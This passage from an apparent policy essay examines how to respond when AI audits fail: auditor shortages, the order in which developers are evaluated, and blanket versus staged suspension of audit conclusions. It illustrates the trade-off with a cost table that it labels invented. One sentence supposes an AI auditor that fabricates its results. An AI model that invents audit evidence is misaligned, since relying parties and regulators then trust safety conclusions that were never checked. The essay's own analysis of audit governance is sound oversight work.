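The last row is probably the best two teams can do. A narrow check might be one direct test of whatever the old auditor got wrong, such as searching the storage for stray copies of the weights. Every developer would have that result within six weeks, and the last full audit would finish only a month later than otherwise.

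Two teams would normally seem to be enough, since five yearly audits need 20 months of a team's work and two teams supply 24. But the four spare months would cover only one extra audit, and the closure creates a need for five at once. Brundage and colleagues favour a broad pool of auditors partly to avoid a single point of failure. They advise governments that introduce audit requirements to monitor the field's capacity, and to consider training programmes or help for new entrants if the field becomes too concentrated. A group of relying parties could also pay a second firm a yearly fee to keep a few people familiar with the developer's systems.

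If the teams choose which developer to evaluate first, they will probably take the client that pays best, and the developer whose failure would do most harm might come last. According to the encyclopedia article, the Code also exempts developers that cannot appoint a qualified evaluator, so a developer could go without outside evaluation during a shortage. A commissioner can settle both points in advance by agreeing an order of priority and barring a developer's major releases while it waits.

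### Suspending everything or withdrawing in stages

Suspending every affected conclusion at once is simple and treats all developers alike, but it also penalizes developers whose controls were sound. A hospital that loses access to one model may move to another that nobody has audited. Auditors would also have a strong reason to hide doubts about a tool if admitting them cancelled every report they had issued.

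Suppose faulty software supported 20 conclusions, each used by one relying party and each with a 20 percent chance of being false. Stopping a use costs $100,000 a month. Continuing to rely on a false conclusion costs $2 million a month for each of the 4 risky uses and $50,000 a month for each of the other 16. These figures are invented.

| Response | Monthly cost of stopped uses | Expected monthly loss from continued uses | Total |
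|---|---|---|---|
| Stop all 20 uses | $2,000,000 | None | $2,000,000 |
| Stop none | None | $1,760,000 | $1,760,000 |
| Stop the 4 risky uses | $400,000 | $160,000 | $560,000 |

With these figures, stopping every use causes the largest loss, slightly more than doing nothing. A risky use is worth stopping if the chance of a false conclusion is above 5 percent. The other 16 uses are not worth stopping even if their conclusions are certainly false, because stopping them causes a larger loss than it prevents.

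The calculation assumes that the auditor can tell which conclusions the fault affected. That is realistic when the fault is a known software defect, but much less so when the auditor has invented evidence. At least three-quarters of the affected BF Borgers clients' filings were defective, and nobody could have identified the sound ones without redoing the work. If an AI auditor is found to have fabricated results, relying parties should treat all its conclusions as suspended from that day.

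Even then, suspending a conclusion need not mean switching off the model. Under the SEC's approach, which blocks new uses and leaves old filings in place, the developer could not rely on the discredited reports to take on new customers or make new releases. That would be too lenient for the claim about the weights, because a thief could still take them during the replacement audit. The developer could ban all copying of the weights for a few weeks, or require two people to approve each copy, with little disruption to its customers.

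Withdrawing evidence in stages gives discretion to whoever sorts its uses by risk, and every developer will argue that its own customers belong in the harmless group. The relying parties should agree on the sorting before any evidence fails. Each temporary limit also needs an end date that matches the wait for replacement audits. If the limits lapse after three months and the last developer waits twelve months for a new audit, its customers will rely for nine months on a conclusion that nobody has checked.
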